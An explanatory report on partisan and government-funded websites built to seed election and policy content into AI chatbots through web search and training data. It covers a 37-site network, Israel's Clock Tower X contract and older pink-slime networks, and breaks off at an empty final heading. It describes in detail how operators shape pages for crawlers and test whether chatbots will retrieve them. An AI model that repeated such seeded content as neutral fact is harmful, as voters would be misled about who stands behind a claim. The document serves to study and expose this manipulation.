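# Websites built to feed partisan election content to AI chatbots in 2026

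## What was reported in October 2026, and how chatbots use the web

Before the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, partisans put up websites for AI chatbots to read. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can search the web while they answer, so a page can reach a voter who never opens it. If a voter asks which candidates care about housing costs, the chatbot may find the page and reword part of it in its answer, often with a link. Publishing pages for this purpose is called seeding. Some researchers call it "LLM grooming" when it is done on a mass scale (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot). *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research on the midterms by Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki, who call a related problem "algorithmic poisoning".

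The potential audience is large, though it is less clear how many people ask chatbots about politics. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Only a small proportion of American voters knowingly turn to chatbots for political information, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a September report from ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation. ISD expects the share to grow. People also read AI-written summaries without asking for them, because search engines now place them above their ordinary results. In Israel, a study by the Israel Internet Association found that one person in four was considering asking AI before deciding how to vote, though they may not all do so, according to QOSHE's *AI chatbots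 are telling Israeli voters exactly what they want to hear*.

### The Semafor report

In October 2026 the American news site Semafor reported that partisans were manipulating chatbots before elections in three countries. On 24 October the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm published a four-sentence summary of the report in Arabic, titled *سيمافور": تلاعب ممنهج بالذكاء الاصطناعي لتوجيه الانتخابات في أميركا وإسرائيل والبرازيل* (2026), or roughly "Semafor: systematic manipulation of AI to steer elections in America, Israel and Brazil". Any quotation in the summary was translated into Arabic, so Semafor's original English may differ from the wording given here.

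According to that summary, Semafor's central claim was that partisan groups were manipulating AI platforms to make them repeat and promote misleading information before decisive votes in Brazil, Israel and the United States.

Cybersecurity firms found thousands of AI-generated websites posing as American local news outlets. One of the firms said the sites' makers wrote them for the AI systems that voters consult, not for voters.

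Emarat Al Youm also reports that Brazil and Israel were trying to contain a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. Experts warned that voters were more open to influence from chatbots, which could steer opinions and discourage people from voting. Emarat Al Youm credits this to the Times of Israel. The reported warning is about chatbots in general, with no mention of a network of websites in either country.

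The last sentence quotes an expert who told Transformer, a newsletter about AI, that people should stop treating AI safety as a finish line and aim for resilience instead. This policy advice adds no evidence about websites.

The summary contains one specific factual claim about fake news sites, and it concerns just the United States. For Brazil and Israel, the summary has only the general charge of manipulation in its opening sentence.

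The American claim is hard to check. Emarat Al Youm does not name the firms that did the counting or the firm it quotes. It gives no exact number, no dates for the count, no list of addresses and no account of how anyone decided that a site was AI-made or posing as local news. It mentions a Times of Israel article without giving a headline or date, and an expert in Transformer without giving a name. The count remains untraced. It may well be correct, but for now it is third-hand, since some firms either told Semafor or published it where Semafor found it, and a translator then passed it on.

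The firm's remark about who the sites are for needs separate evidence. A count can establish that the sites exist, but an investigator has to infer their makers' intent from other evidence, such as a site having almost no human visitors or containing code that only a machine would read.

### "Thousands", and the networks with names

The networks that investigators have described by name are much smaller. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes an American network. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) puts that network at 37 sites, ten of them posing as local news. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, is larger. It is known to have created at least 300 fake websites, including 94 that targeted Germany's federal election of February 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register*,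 which relays threat research by Insikt Group.

Reaching 2,000 sites, the lowest number "thousands" could mean, would take about 54 networks of 37 sites each, or nearly seven the size of CopyCop. Either somebody has found many networks that have no public name, or the firms counted something broader than networks that seed chatbots with election content.

Older counts make the broader reading plausible. O'Connor reported in *Watch Out* (2024) that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 1,121 AI-generated websites by 11 November 2024, with new ones appearing daily. Two more years at that pace, with better and cheaper models, could easily bring the total into the thousands. But NewsGuard's count combined disinformation operations with content farms, which publish junk to earn advertising money, and many of these sites have nothing to do with elections. O'Connor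 also wrote that a site claiming to cover local news is more likely than not to be fake, which reflects the collapse of real local newspapers as much as the growth of imitations.

Check Point, an Israeli-American cybersecurity company, saw more than 5,000 websites themed around the midterms appear from January 2026 onwards, according to TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US midterm elections spotted going live* (2026). This count is unlikely to be Semafor's source. Check Point's *The 2026 U.S. Midterms Have a Cyber Problem* (2026) lists the most likely threats as phishing, brand impersonation, password theft and abuse of domain names. A phishing page works only if a person visits it and types something in, unlike a page written for machines. Check Point also describes fake news sites from the Russia-linked operation Doppelganger, but those are clones of major outlets,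 whereas the firms in Semafor's report found imitations of small local ones. Emarat Al Youm's summary does not connect the two counts.

The number of sites is a poor guide to their influence. A chatbot reads a handful of pages to answer a question, and sites that its search doesn't select have no effect on the answer, so one well-placed site can have more influence than a thousand others. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, drew attention to the Ballot Brief, an election reference site that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI and controls. Several leading chatbots cited the site when Washington Post reporters tested them.

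### Three elections in a month

All three countries in Semafor's report had national elections within about thirty days. Brazil held the first round of its general election on Sunday 4 October, with runoffs set for Sunday 25 October. Israel's election was due in late October, by law no later than the 27th. The American midterms followed on Tuesday 3 November (Drozdiak, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, 2026). Emarat Al Youm's summary came out the day before Brazil's runoff and ten days before the American vote.

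Americans were already voting by then. Early voting in Texas had begun on 19 October. A site that went up in mid-October was late for some voters but early enough for others, so it mattered how quickly a new page could get into a chatbot's answers. That depends on how the page reaches the chatbot.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Given the words "The capital of Brazil is", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, to every fragment of a word). The probability is high for "Brasília", lower for "Rio" and close to zero for "umbrella". The model picks one word, adds it to the text and repeats the process, using all the earlier text each time. A chatbot is a language model with further training in holding a conversation, combined with other software that now usually includes a search tool.

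The model gets its probabilities from training. A company collects a huge amount of text, called training data, much of it from the public web. It then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts that text well. Programs called crawlers collect much of the text by automatically visiting web pages and copying them. Crawlers also copy pages for search engine indexes.

Most pages leave only a slight change in the model's billions of numbers, blended with the changes from all the other text, and the finished model cannot look up the originals. It can therefore state a fact correctly without being able to identify the source, and it can state a falsehood in the same tone. Its training also covers nothing that happened after the company stopped collecting text.

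Web retrieval, a live search while the chatbot is answering, fills that gap. The chatbot sends a query to a search index, gets back some pages, and adds text from them to the model's input along with the user's question. The model then predicts an answer that follows from all of this text. The retrieved text is available only during that conversation and does not permanently change the model. The chatbot can then show citations, which are links to the pages it presents as the sources of its statements.

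### One page, two routes

Suppose a site publishes a page on 1 October praising an obscure state auditor candidate's plan to cut waste. Within a few days, a search engine's crawler has copied the page. A voter asks a chatbot about the race, and the chatbot searches the web, finds little else, and repeats the praise with a link to the page. The owner takes the site down on 5 November. Once the search engine updates its index, the page stops appearing in new answers.

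Meanwhile a different crawler has copied the same page for a training set. A company trains a model on that set and releases it some months later. Somebody asks this model about the auditor, without a web search, and the model may say that the auditor is known for cutting waste. There is no link, because no page was in front of it. Taking down the site has changed nothing, since the text has already done its work on the model's numbers. (It may also have done no detectable work. One page among billions usually counts for very little, which is a reason for anyone pursuing this route to publish in bulk.)

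Web content can affect a chatbot's answers slowly but lastingly through training, or quickly through retrieval, which leaves traces that an outsider can see. For a site that appeared in September or October 2026, retrieval was almost certainly the only route that could affect answers by 3 November. Companies update their models every few months, but they have to collect text before training starts, so a page from the last weeks of a campaign would seldom be included. Pages from 2026 that got into training sets are more likely to affect chatbots' answers at later elections.

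On 20 October a video, probably AI-generated, appeared online and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 2 November, reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's falsehoods. Thirteen days is very little time for a claim to pass through training, which suggests that the tools found it through web search. In the Post's tests, as Werdmuller quotes them, Anthropic's Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit organisations, then began linking frequently to the Ballot Brief in the second round. The new links suggest that Claude's search results had changed between rounds.

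Web access can make a chatbot better informed but less reliable on contested news. TIME's *Chatbots parroting Russian propaganda* reported that NewsGuard tested ten leading models and found them more likely to share false information on certain news topics than a year earlier, and that chatbots had gained the ability to search in that time. The models also changed in other ways during that year, so search may not account for the whole increase, but it does let chatbots find and repeat newly invented stories that a model without search couldn't.

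Citations are the best evidence outsiders have of which pages a chatbot retrieved, and most tests of partisan sites count them. But a chatbot may link to a page that contributed little to the sentence beside the link, or draw on a page it never cites. Citation counts also don't show what the model absorbed in training.

### False, slanted and undisclosed content

The phrase "misleading information" in Emarat Al Youm's summary covers several different things. A fictional candidate, Ellen Marsh, who is running for Congress in the fictional town of Millbrook, can illustrate the differences.

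**False content** is untrue, such as a website's report that a court convicted Marsh of tax fraud in 2019 when no court did. Anyone with access to the records can show that the claim is wrong. The accusation against Talarico was false, and so were the stories on the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Lawfare described these two sites as Russian propaganda fronts that chatbots had failed to distinguish from real local papers.

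**Slanted content** can be accurate in every sentence and still leave a lopsided impression. A website correctly reports that Marsh voted against the school budget in March, but leaves out that she voted for a larger one in April. A fact-checker checking each line finds nothing to correct. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who warned about this sort of material in Politico Magazine, writing that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

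**Undisclosed content** hides who is behind it. The "Millbrook Ledger" publishes a fair and accurate account of Marsh's housing plan, but the site doesn't disclose that Marsh's own campaign consultant pays for it. Fact-checking the text might not reveal the deception, which is about the source. Sites that pose as local newspapers and hide their political funding are called "pink slime", after a meat filler. Operatives on both the left and the right finance them, according to AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*. The disguise seems to work on people, since AARP also cites a Yale study in which readers often trusted fake local news sites more than real ones.

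The categories overlap. The Ledger could hide its sponsor, slant its coverage and also print the tax story. Slant can also be open, as on Marsh's campaign website, which praises her under her own name. That is ordinary politics, and a chatbot can reasonably cite the site for Marsh's position on housing if the answer makes clear that the information comes from her campaign.

The campaign's website shows visitors the candidate's logo and a line stating who paid for the page. When a chatbot condenses the page into two sentences of neutral prose, it can drop both, and a voter who doesn't follow the link may mistake open advocacy for an impartial summary. Following a link to the Ledger wouldn't help, because the site looks like a newspaper.

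## The US sites: who ran them and what they said

On the evening of 15 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterms, someone registered 37 web addresses that were then used for websites promoting Democratic candidates. VisionHeight, an Israeli company that tracks the servers and domains behind cyberattacks, published its findings about the network on 14 October, and Huo's report for NPR followed on 30 October. VisionHeight has not identified the people behind the sites.

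### The 37 sites

Some of the sites borrow a state's nickname, such as the "Wolverine State Report" (Michigan), the "Peach State Bulletin" (Georgia) and the "Tarheel State Report" (North Carolina) (Johnson, 2026, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*). VisionHeight initially found sites in six states, usually five or six per state. Some present themselves as news outlets and others as opinion sites, and they cite one another. A person or program looking for a second source to back up a claim will therefore find one, but it comes from the same operator.

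Huo reported that each of the ten sites posing as local news outlets promotes one Democrat in a competitive House race. The Kalamazoo Beacon, named after a city in Michigan, ran 16 stories, all about Sean McCann.

Across the network, Johnson found hundreds of nearly identical statements of the form "Candidate X is the stronger choice", each addressed to people with a particular concern, such as taxes or housing. Johnson thought no human reader would find the text coherent or compelling, but each statement answers a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as which candidate is better on housing costs. The sites also allow the big American AI companies' crawlers, which many news sites block.

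Little of this content is outright fabrication, such as an invented criminal conviction. Whether a candidate is "the stronger choice" on housing is a judgement that nobody can fact-check. Huo noted that most of the 37 sites are openly partisan and link to records, which makes their factual statements easier to check than those in an ordinary campaign leaflet. The slant comes mainly from what the sites choose to cover, as in the Beacon's 16 stories about one man. The ten imitation news outlets do make one false claim, that they are news outlets.

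The openly partisan sites are harder to classify because a site can be open about which candidate it prefers and still hide who pays for it. VisionHeight describes all 37 sites as anonymous. Voters can see that an openly partisan site is advocacy but not whether it comes from the candidate's campaign, a rich donor or a stranger, and they would probably trust the three to different degrees.

VisionHeight describes all 37 sites as "local news" sites, in quotation marks, on *Resource center*, its list of publications. Huo, reporting for NPR, counted ten. Both descriptions may be defensible, since even an opinion site called the "Peach State Bulletin" sounds local. But the difference matters for Semafor's report of "thousands" of fake local news sites, because a stricter definition could reduce that number considerably.

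VisionHeight may be one of the firms that Semafor relied on, though this is a guess based on two statements. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Nitsan Daniel, told Johnson that the operator had built the content to influence AI crawlers and models, and Emarat Al Youm attributes a similar remark to an unnamed firm.

By the time Daniel spoke to Johnson, the company had extended its findings to at least 14 states and 460 pages of content. One site can hold many pages, so the network had not necessarily grown much. The content dealt with House races in at least seven of those states. Elsewhere it dealt with secretaries of state, who run elections in most states, and with judges and local offices. The evidence below for a single operator covers only the original 37 sites. The link between those sites and the later finds rests on VisionHeight's judgement.

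### What the registration times prove

When someone buys a domain (the name part of a web address), a registry records the time of the sale. Anyone can look up that time and the company that sold the domain. The buyer's name is usually missing because sellers replace it with the details of a privacy service. Registration data are therefore good evidence of when a site's owner acted, but they rarely identify the owner.

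All 37 sites date from 15 September, and the operator registered 36 of them within eight minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. That is too fast for someone to think up, enter and pay for names one at a time, so the operator almost certainly prepared a list and gave it to a program or a seller's bulk order form.

Thirty-six of the sites were registered within the same few minutes of one evening. The only reasonable explanation is that they had a single operator, meaning a person, a team or an account that placed the order, because 36 strangers in several states would not all have chosen those minutes by chance. Andreas Sjöstedt of Erebus also checked the evidence, so the finding doesn't rest on VisionHeight alone. The evidence for the 37th site is slightly weaker. It was registered on the same date, but many thousands of people register a domain on any given day, so linking it to the network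 requires other evidence, such as its content.

One operator could have run the sites for several sponsors. Political consultants and web developers often register domains for other people, so a consultant could have bought these for a campaign, a donor or several clients. The operator could also be a volunteer who paid for them personally. At the usual $10 to $15 each, 37 domains cost roughly $400 to $550, and filling them with AI-generated text adds little, so almost anyone could have paid for the sites.

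The content narrows things down a little. Someone who promotes Democrats in close House races probably wants Democrats to win them. That description fits a party committee, a lone enthusiast and a foreign government with a preference, and the text does nothing to separate them. (A Republican could have built the sites to embarrass the other side, but promoting your opponents for seven weeks is a risky way to do it.)

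Daniel told Johnson that the operator's identity mattered less than how easily others, foreign or domestic, could copy the method. That priority makes sense for a company that sells defences against such methods, but it is less helpful to voters, who need to know where a recommendation came from to decide how far to trust it.

Investigators can also connect sites through shared technical features. VisionHeight's *The Infrastructure Intelligence Graph* (2026), an announcement of one of its products, describes a phishing campaign that might involve 47 domains from eight sellers, 23 IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and five slightly different security certificates. An analyst starts from one suspicious address and looks for others that share one of these features. Hosting companies often put many unrelated customers on one IP address, so a shared address proves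 little by itself. A shared certificate is usually better evidence, since someone had to request it for all the names on it. But an analyst can map a whole network this way without identifying the person who paid for it.

Operators sometimes reveal more through carelessness. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network that researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising for fraud, traced to a single group. The group had left its instructions to the AI in the sites' publicly readable code. Its motive was advertising money, which shows that a large batch of AI-written sites from one source may have no political purpose.

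Company records can reveal more about who is behind a site than domain records do. In April 2022, five websites appeared that looked like independent news outlets for battleground states. The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up 'Fake News' Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters* relays NewsGuard's finding that someone had incorporated a nonprofit called American Independent Media in Washington five days before the sites came online. The papers listed the law firm of Marc Elias, a prominent Democratic elections lawyer, as the incorporator. An incorporator files the documents that create a company and need not own, run or fund it, but the record still ties the sites to a named nonprofit and to a law firm that works for one party. Nobody has published anything comparable for the 37 sites.

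### The Ballot Brief

Ben Torres Ezrick, the owner of the Ballot Brief, by contrast, talks to reporters under his own name. He was frustrated by how hard it was to find information on political candidates and decided to put it all in one place, according to the Washington Post story *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026). He sent AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own, across the web to collect data on thousands of candidates, and their findings became the profiles on his website. Ballotpedia, a long-established site that does a similar job, relies on about 90 people.

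Ezrick wanted both chatbots and people to read the Ballot Brief, which makes it a case of seeding and, judging by the Post's tests, a successful one. He says he aims to give voters as much information as possible without being "their sole resource". He adds in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) that the site draws on official government sources and that accuracy is very important to him.

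Duncan and Schaul report that the Post nevertheless found many errors. The site credited Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. It merged two men named Robert Garcia, both running in California, into one profile. It gave several House members the wrong committee jobs, and some profiles lacked voting records or wrongly stated that a member seemed to have no campaign website. These look like the mistakes of an automated process with too few checks, since a program that matches records by name will easily combine two people who share one. Ezrick made several changes to the site after the Post showed him its findings.

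Werdmuller's headline calls Ezrick "right-wing", based on his last job as chief marketing officer of the video platform Rumble. Werdmuller describes Rumble as far-right, and Schaul and Duncan point out that it powers Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. But in announcing Ezrick's appointment, Rumble (2025) listed his earlier jobs as head of brand at Zoom, head of brand and growth at Google Maps and head of consumer marketing at Waze. His marketing career is weak evidence of his politics, and even weaker evidence that his website favours a party in what it tells voters.

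So far, the evidence shows that the Ballot Brief has an accuracy problem, but nobody has demonstrated that it is partisan. The Post's tests measured accuracy and citations, and the errors they turned up don't consistently help either side. An election site also called The Ballot Brief, at a different web address and possibly an earlier version of the same project, organises its material by office and district without endorsing anyone. It describes itself as nonpartisan, though that doesn't prove it is. Better evidence would come from comparing the profiles of the two main candidates in each of a hundred races, including their length, their tone, and which votes and controversies each one leaves out.

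Duncan and Schaul name two other new sites that chatbots regularly cited, both tiny and almost entirely dependent on AI. DecodeTheVote has AI personas describe candidates' records, and Smarter.Vote, founded by Jacob Loukota, also tries to forecast results. They found an even smaller site, myvotega.com, which covers Georgia and labels much of its content as AI-generated. It placed Burke County in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he told the Post, and he corrected the mistake.

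The clearest factual errors in these American cases come from people who gave their names and seem to have been trying to help. A Burke County voter who got the wrong district from ChatGPT was worse informed about the ballot than one who got an accurate but flattering account of Sean McCann. But Cronin could fix his mistake in a day because a reporter knew whom to call. A reporter who found a mistake on the Kalamazoo Beacon would have had more trouble finding someone to correct it.

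### The older networks

Political groups have published imitation local news since long before chatbots existed. In Huo's report, Renée DiResta and Patrick Warren, who both study influence campaigns, differ over whether to emphasize that the 37 sites are deceptive or that they continue an old practice. The history supports the second description, but it doesn't make the practice honest.

According to Michigan Public's *What's news, what's fake news, and do all voters know the difference?* (2014), a Republican group attacked Democratic candidates for Congress that year through 20 websites that resembled news sites, including one called "South Michigan Update". Kalamazoo also had an imitation newspaper before the Beacon, the Kalamazoo Times. AFP described it as nearly identical to more than a dozen other Michigan sites, such as the Lansing Sun and the Battle Creek Times, all belonging to a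 group with links to conservative activists. The Times carried no advertisements and offered no subscriptions, and many of its articles were weeks old or were press releases.

The largest network is Metric Media, which is conservative. In 2019 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, discovered at least 450 local and business news sites in one network, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Metric Media had set up at least 189 of them across ten states in the preceding twelve months. Each site was already distributing thousands of articles generated by an algorithm, along with a smaller number reported by people. The Tow Center later put the network at nearly 1,300 sites, according to another Columbia Journalism Review article.

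In June 2024 NewsGuard counted 1,265 pink slime sites in the United States, slightly more than the 1,213 websites of real local newspapers. This count is separate from its tally of AI-generated websites. NewsGuard's total for all networks is lower than the Tow Center's figure for Metric Media alone, perhaps because some sites closed between the two counts or because the two teams counted differently. Both figures are too old to show how many of these sites were active in the 2026 campaign.

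Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reported that eight organisations, four leaning conservative and four leaning progressive, supported most of the sites in NewsGuard's study. Metric Media backed the vast majority of the sites, so the two sides were far from equal in size. Axios also calculated that 45 per cent of the sites were aimed at communities in swing states.

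Researchers know more about who funded Metric Media than about who funded the 37 sites. Nonprofits and political action committees (PACs, groups that raise and spend money on elections) spent $14 million on the network in 2021 and 2022, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That is nearly $11,000 for each of its 1,300 sites, though the money may not all have gone to the websites. An earlier article in the Columbia Journalism Review traced at least $1.6 million to three PACs and described the network's work for conservative groups. The network hosted websites, paid for by a PAC, that attacked particular politicians and policies. Its local news sites also ran articles boosting candidates the PACs supported. The article called the $1.6 million extremely small compared with the $9 billion that analysts expected the whole election to cost.

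Researchers learned this from financial disclosures. NewsGuard has pointed out that partisan networks often provide little or no information about their political aims, so readers of a Metric Media site would not have learned it from the site. A PAC can meet its legal duty to report a payment even though the article it helped produce looks like independent reporting to readers.

These networks have published all three kinds of misleading content. The New York Sun reported that Metric Media's sites repeated Trump's talking points about rigged elections, which were false. Slant is harder to notice. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, a study of the network's content, gives the example of a site that posts neutral updates on voter registration deadlines beside opinion pieces warning of voter fraud. The deadlines are correct and useful, but they also make the site look like a public service,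 which makes the warnings seem more credible.

In 2022, Dan Proft, a conservative talk show host, ran both a PAC and a network of news sites in Illinois to help Republicans. People also received papers from the network in the mail. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the printed editions NPR reviewed carried no clear disclosure of that agenda. IPM Newsroom's *Right-wing 'zombie' papers attack Illinois Democrats ahead of elections* describes a misleading account of changes to bail, which ran with photographs of 36 men, all but four of them people of colour. Under the actual changes, judges would keep the power to decide whether people facing serious charges posed a threat.

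The "zombie" in that headline is a publication that takes over the name of a real but defunct local newspaper, along with the reputation it built over decades. In *Local News Hijacking*, Sowa Lepird and Carley (2025) reviewed seven cases between 2007 and 2024 in which someone created local news websites to influence the people of a region. Reviving dead papers was a recurring method.

Democrats built their own, smaller networks. At least 51 sites with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald appeared in ten swing states in 2021 and 2022, according to Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022). They mixed local news from elsewhere and short pieces about sports teams and attractions with heavily slanted articles that boosted Democrats and attacked Republicans. The five sites that NewsGuard tied to American Independent Media did much the same. Arvanitis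 and Sadeghi (2022), in *Just in time for the midterms*, found that they ran stories about Pennsylvania's best lakes for a summer visit. These harmless stories, like Metric Media's registration deadlines, were there to make the rest look trustworthy.

The Kalamazoo Beacon published only stories about McCann. That would have been a strange choice for an operator trying to win over human readers, but a chatbot searching for information about McCann doesn't need other news, so the operator could leave it out.

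The older networks also had to find an audience, and often paid to reach one. The five Democratic sites advertised on Facebook and published in print, and other networks sent newspapers by post. NewsGuard found partisan groups mailing newspapers again in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Ohio in 2024. Sites without that kind of support could go almost unread. The Morning Mirror, which the Columbia Journalism Review linked to efforts to elect Democrats, had no bylines or masthead, often reused text from candidates' own websites, and seemed to attract no audience on social media. It named its owner as Star Spangled Media LLC, but the unfamiliar company name told readers very little. A site with no regular readers was nearly useless in 2022, but it may now influence voters if a chatbot can find it.

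Warren and DiResta therefore don't necessarily disagree. Imitation newspapers, hidden sponsors and automated writing were all in use by 2019. But readers who visited the older sites might notice the stale press releases on the Kalamazoo Times, or wonder why a newspaper had no advertisements. A chatbot's summary removes those clues, which makes the same disguise harder to detect.

The Main Street Sentinel, an older site, comes close to what the 37 sites were trying to do. It was short-lived, looked like local news and reached people in Michigan through Facebook. Political mailers then cited its articles as evidence. The Columbia Journalism Review analysed 92 mailers about Michigan candidates and found 69 citations of the Sentinel. The mailers came from a project of Forward Majority Action, a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures and does not disclose its donors. In the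 six other states where the project sent mailers, most citations were to campaign websites, social media posts, advocacy groups and real local news outlets. Michigan voters who had never visited the Sentinel saw it cited as a source, much as a voter in 2026 might see the Beacon's name under a chatbot's answer.

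## Sites paid for by governments

Nobody has shown who paid for the 37 sites that promoted Democrats, but the Israeli government's payments for its own set of websites are in public records. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law, requires people who do publicity or political work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts, list the payments they receive and label what they publish. One registrant is Clock Tower X, an Ohio firm owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. In its contract, the firm promises to influence what chatbots tell people.

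The Israeli sites defend Israel and its wars to an American audience. They don't promote candidates, and the contract's stated purpose is to combat antisemitism, so they aren't election interference. But they are the best-documented case of seeding, because the sponsor, price and intention are all in writing. The Russian operations described later in this section have targeted elections more, but outsiders have had to infer who runs them.

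### The Clock Tower X contract

Reports date the contract to either August or September 2025 because they refer to different steps. Clock Tower X drafted it on 27 August, according to Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a less military American foreign policy. The firm signed it on 8 September, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reported that the firm registered as a foreign agent on 18 September.

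The first version was worth $6 million, paid over four months at $1.5 million a month, and Parscale's firm agreed to add matching funds. Shaw writes that in return Israel would get at least 100 original pieces of content and 5,000 variants of them each month, with 80 per cent of it for young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. The firm would also buy 50 million advertising views a month at an average of less than $2 per thousand. That comes to under $100,000 a month, a small part of the monthly fee.

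Only one line of the contract concerns chatbots. It commits the firm to building websites and other content that will "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of language model behind ChatGPT. The phrase most likely means that chatbots should describe Israel in the terms its government prefers. The contract sets numerical targets for videos and advertising views, but none for chatbots.

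Press reports give at least four totals for the contract, which kept growing. Poulson reported in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a filing of 26 December 2025 raised it from $6 million to $9 million. By 3 March 2026 Clock Tower X had received $15 million in six instalments, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). On 7 June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement, dated 2 June, that sets a fee of $4.5 million a month from April to October, three times the original rate. Those seven months come to $31.5 million, which added to the earlier $15 million gives the $46.5 million that most recent reports use. The $31.5 million is the amount scheduled in the agreement, which may differ from what Israel has paid.

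The money reaches Clock Tower X through Havas Media Germany, a Frankfurt company owned by the French advertising group Havas. Havas's American subsidiary was registered as an agent of Israel and had to itemise what it received, but it ended its registration on 31 October 2025, a week after the first payment to Clock Tower X. The German company counts as a foreign client under the law, so it files nothing. The Guardian therefore had to piece the campaign together from the separate filings of each American contractor.

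### Where the money went

Most of the money that investigators have traced was not spent on websites. *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) cites a filing in which Clock Tower X reported passing $13 million to other firms, several of them run by Parscale's political allies. A version co-published by Responsible Statecraft, *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*, breaks down the sum. SparkFire, which runs AI-written text message conversations, received $6 million. Portman Road Strategies, run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for advertising, polling and consulting. Clock Tower X also spent more than $500,000 on advertisements through Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer, and paid nearly as much to a software company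 called Three Tech.

Americans received millions of the text messages from "Emma", "Sarah" or "John" of a group called Friends for Peace, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026). The bots behind them often sent people links to Parscale's websites and videos, so the sites had some use for human readers.

Nobody has published a separate figure for the websites. One clause of the $46.5 million contract covers influencing chatbots, so the total is a poor guide to what it costs to seed content for them.

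Market Brew did the technical work on the sites. The company models how search engines rank pages, and Parscale's firm is an investor. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, the team built an imitation AI platform to test whether it would draw on their pages, and found that it favoured well-sourced, tightly organised text in a factual tone. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, describes the aim more modestly than the contract does. He told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that a publisher can only make its facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. That is a reasonable account of how web retrieval works, but a chatbot that uses a source Israel paid for may well adopt Israel's framing in its answer.

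### The sites and their readers

Counts of the sites range from seven to eleven. Around the start of 2026, Poulson listed nine brands, of which eight were websites and one, Allies for Peace, was a video channel. The war with Iran then led to new sites. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* named eleven: Poulson's eight plus Compassion Pulse, Cognitura and Truth About Iran. The investigative outlet Drop Site found ten in July 2026, and the Guardian reported seven in August. These later counts may be lower because some sites closed or because the reporters counted differently. Axios's figure of nine may cover only the sites that Market Brew's team built.

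Each site has its own name, slogan and subject. Allyvia covers the military alliance, Econora trade, Innovascope technology, Culturavia religious and cultural ties, and Justorium law. Paxpoint presents Israel as a country that seeks peace, while FactSignal and Feeding You Fiction present themselves as fact-checkers. A reader who came across three of these sites could easily take them for independent organisations. However, a line at the bottom of each site states that Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel".

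Much of the content is slanted rather than plainly false. Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), a Paxpoint article, argues that the Palestinian Authority still pays prisoners and the families of "martyrs" after promising to stop. It cites recent reporting and an American law on the subject, and a fact-checker could test its claims. The slant comes from the site, which is about "peace" but places the obstacles to it on one side. Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026), which appeared on Justorium on 8 June, defended a strike on Iran as "a necessary demonstration", which is opinion. An Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February argued for an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel.

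Other articles make factual claims about the dead. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* reports that one asserts most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another raises doubts about the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. A label naming the sponsor doesn't correct any false claims in these articles.

Few people read any of this. Drop Site found that most of the sites have a few hundred unique visitors a month. Poulson found 364 views on the video at the centre of Allyvia's homepage, and about 8,900 on the most popular video from Allies for Peace. Yet the firm kept publishing, and an index kept by the U.S. Department of Justice lists 38 filings of its material between 29 May and 2 August 2026, roughly one every two days in July. Not all of these were web articles; Clock Tower X's *This is how we keep America safe* (2026)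 is an email promoting an advertisement for the Truth About Iran site. A publisher who wanted human readers would normally change its approach after months of such low readership. The low readership and the line in the contract make it hard to doubt that machines were a main audience.

### Whether chatbots used them

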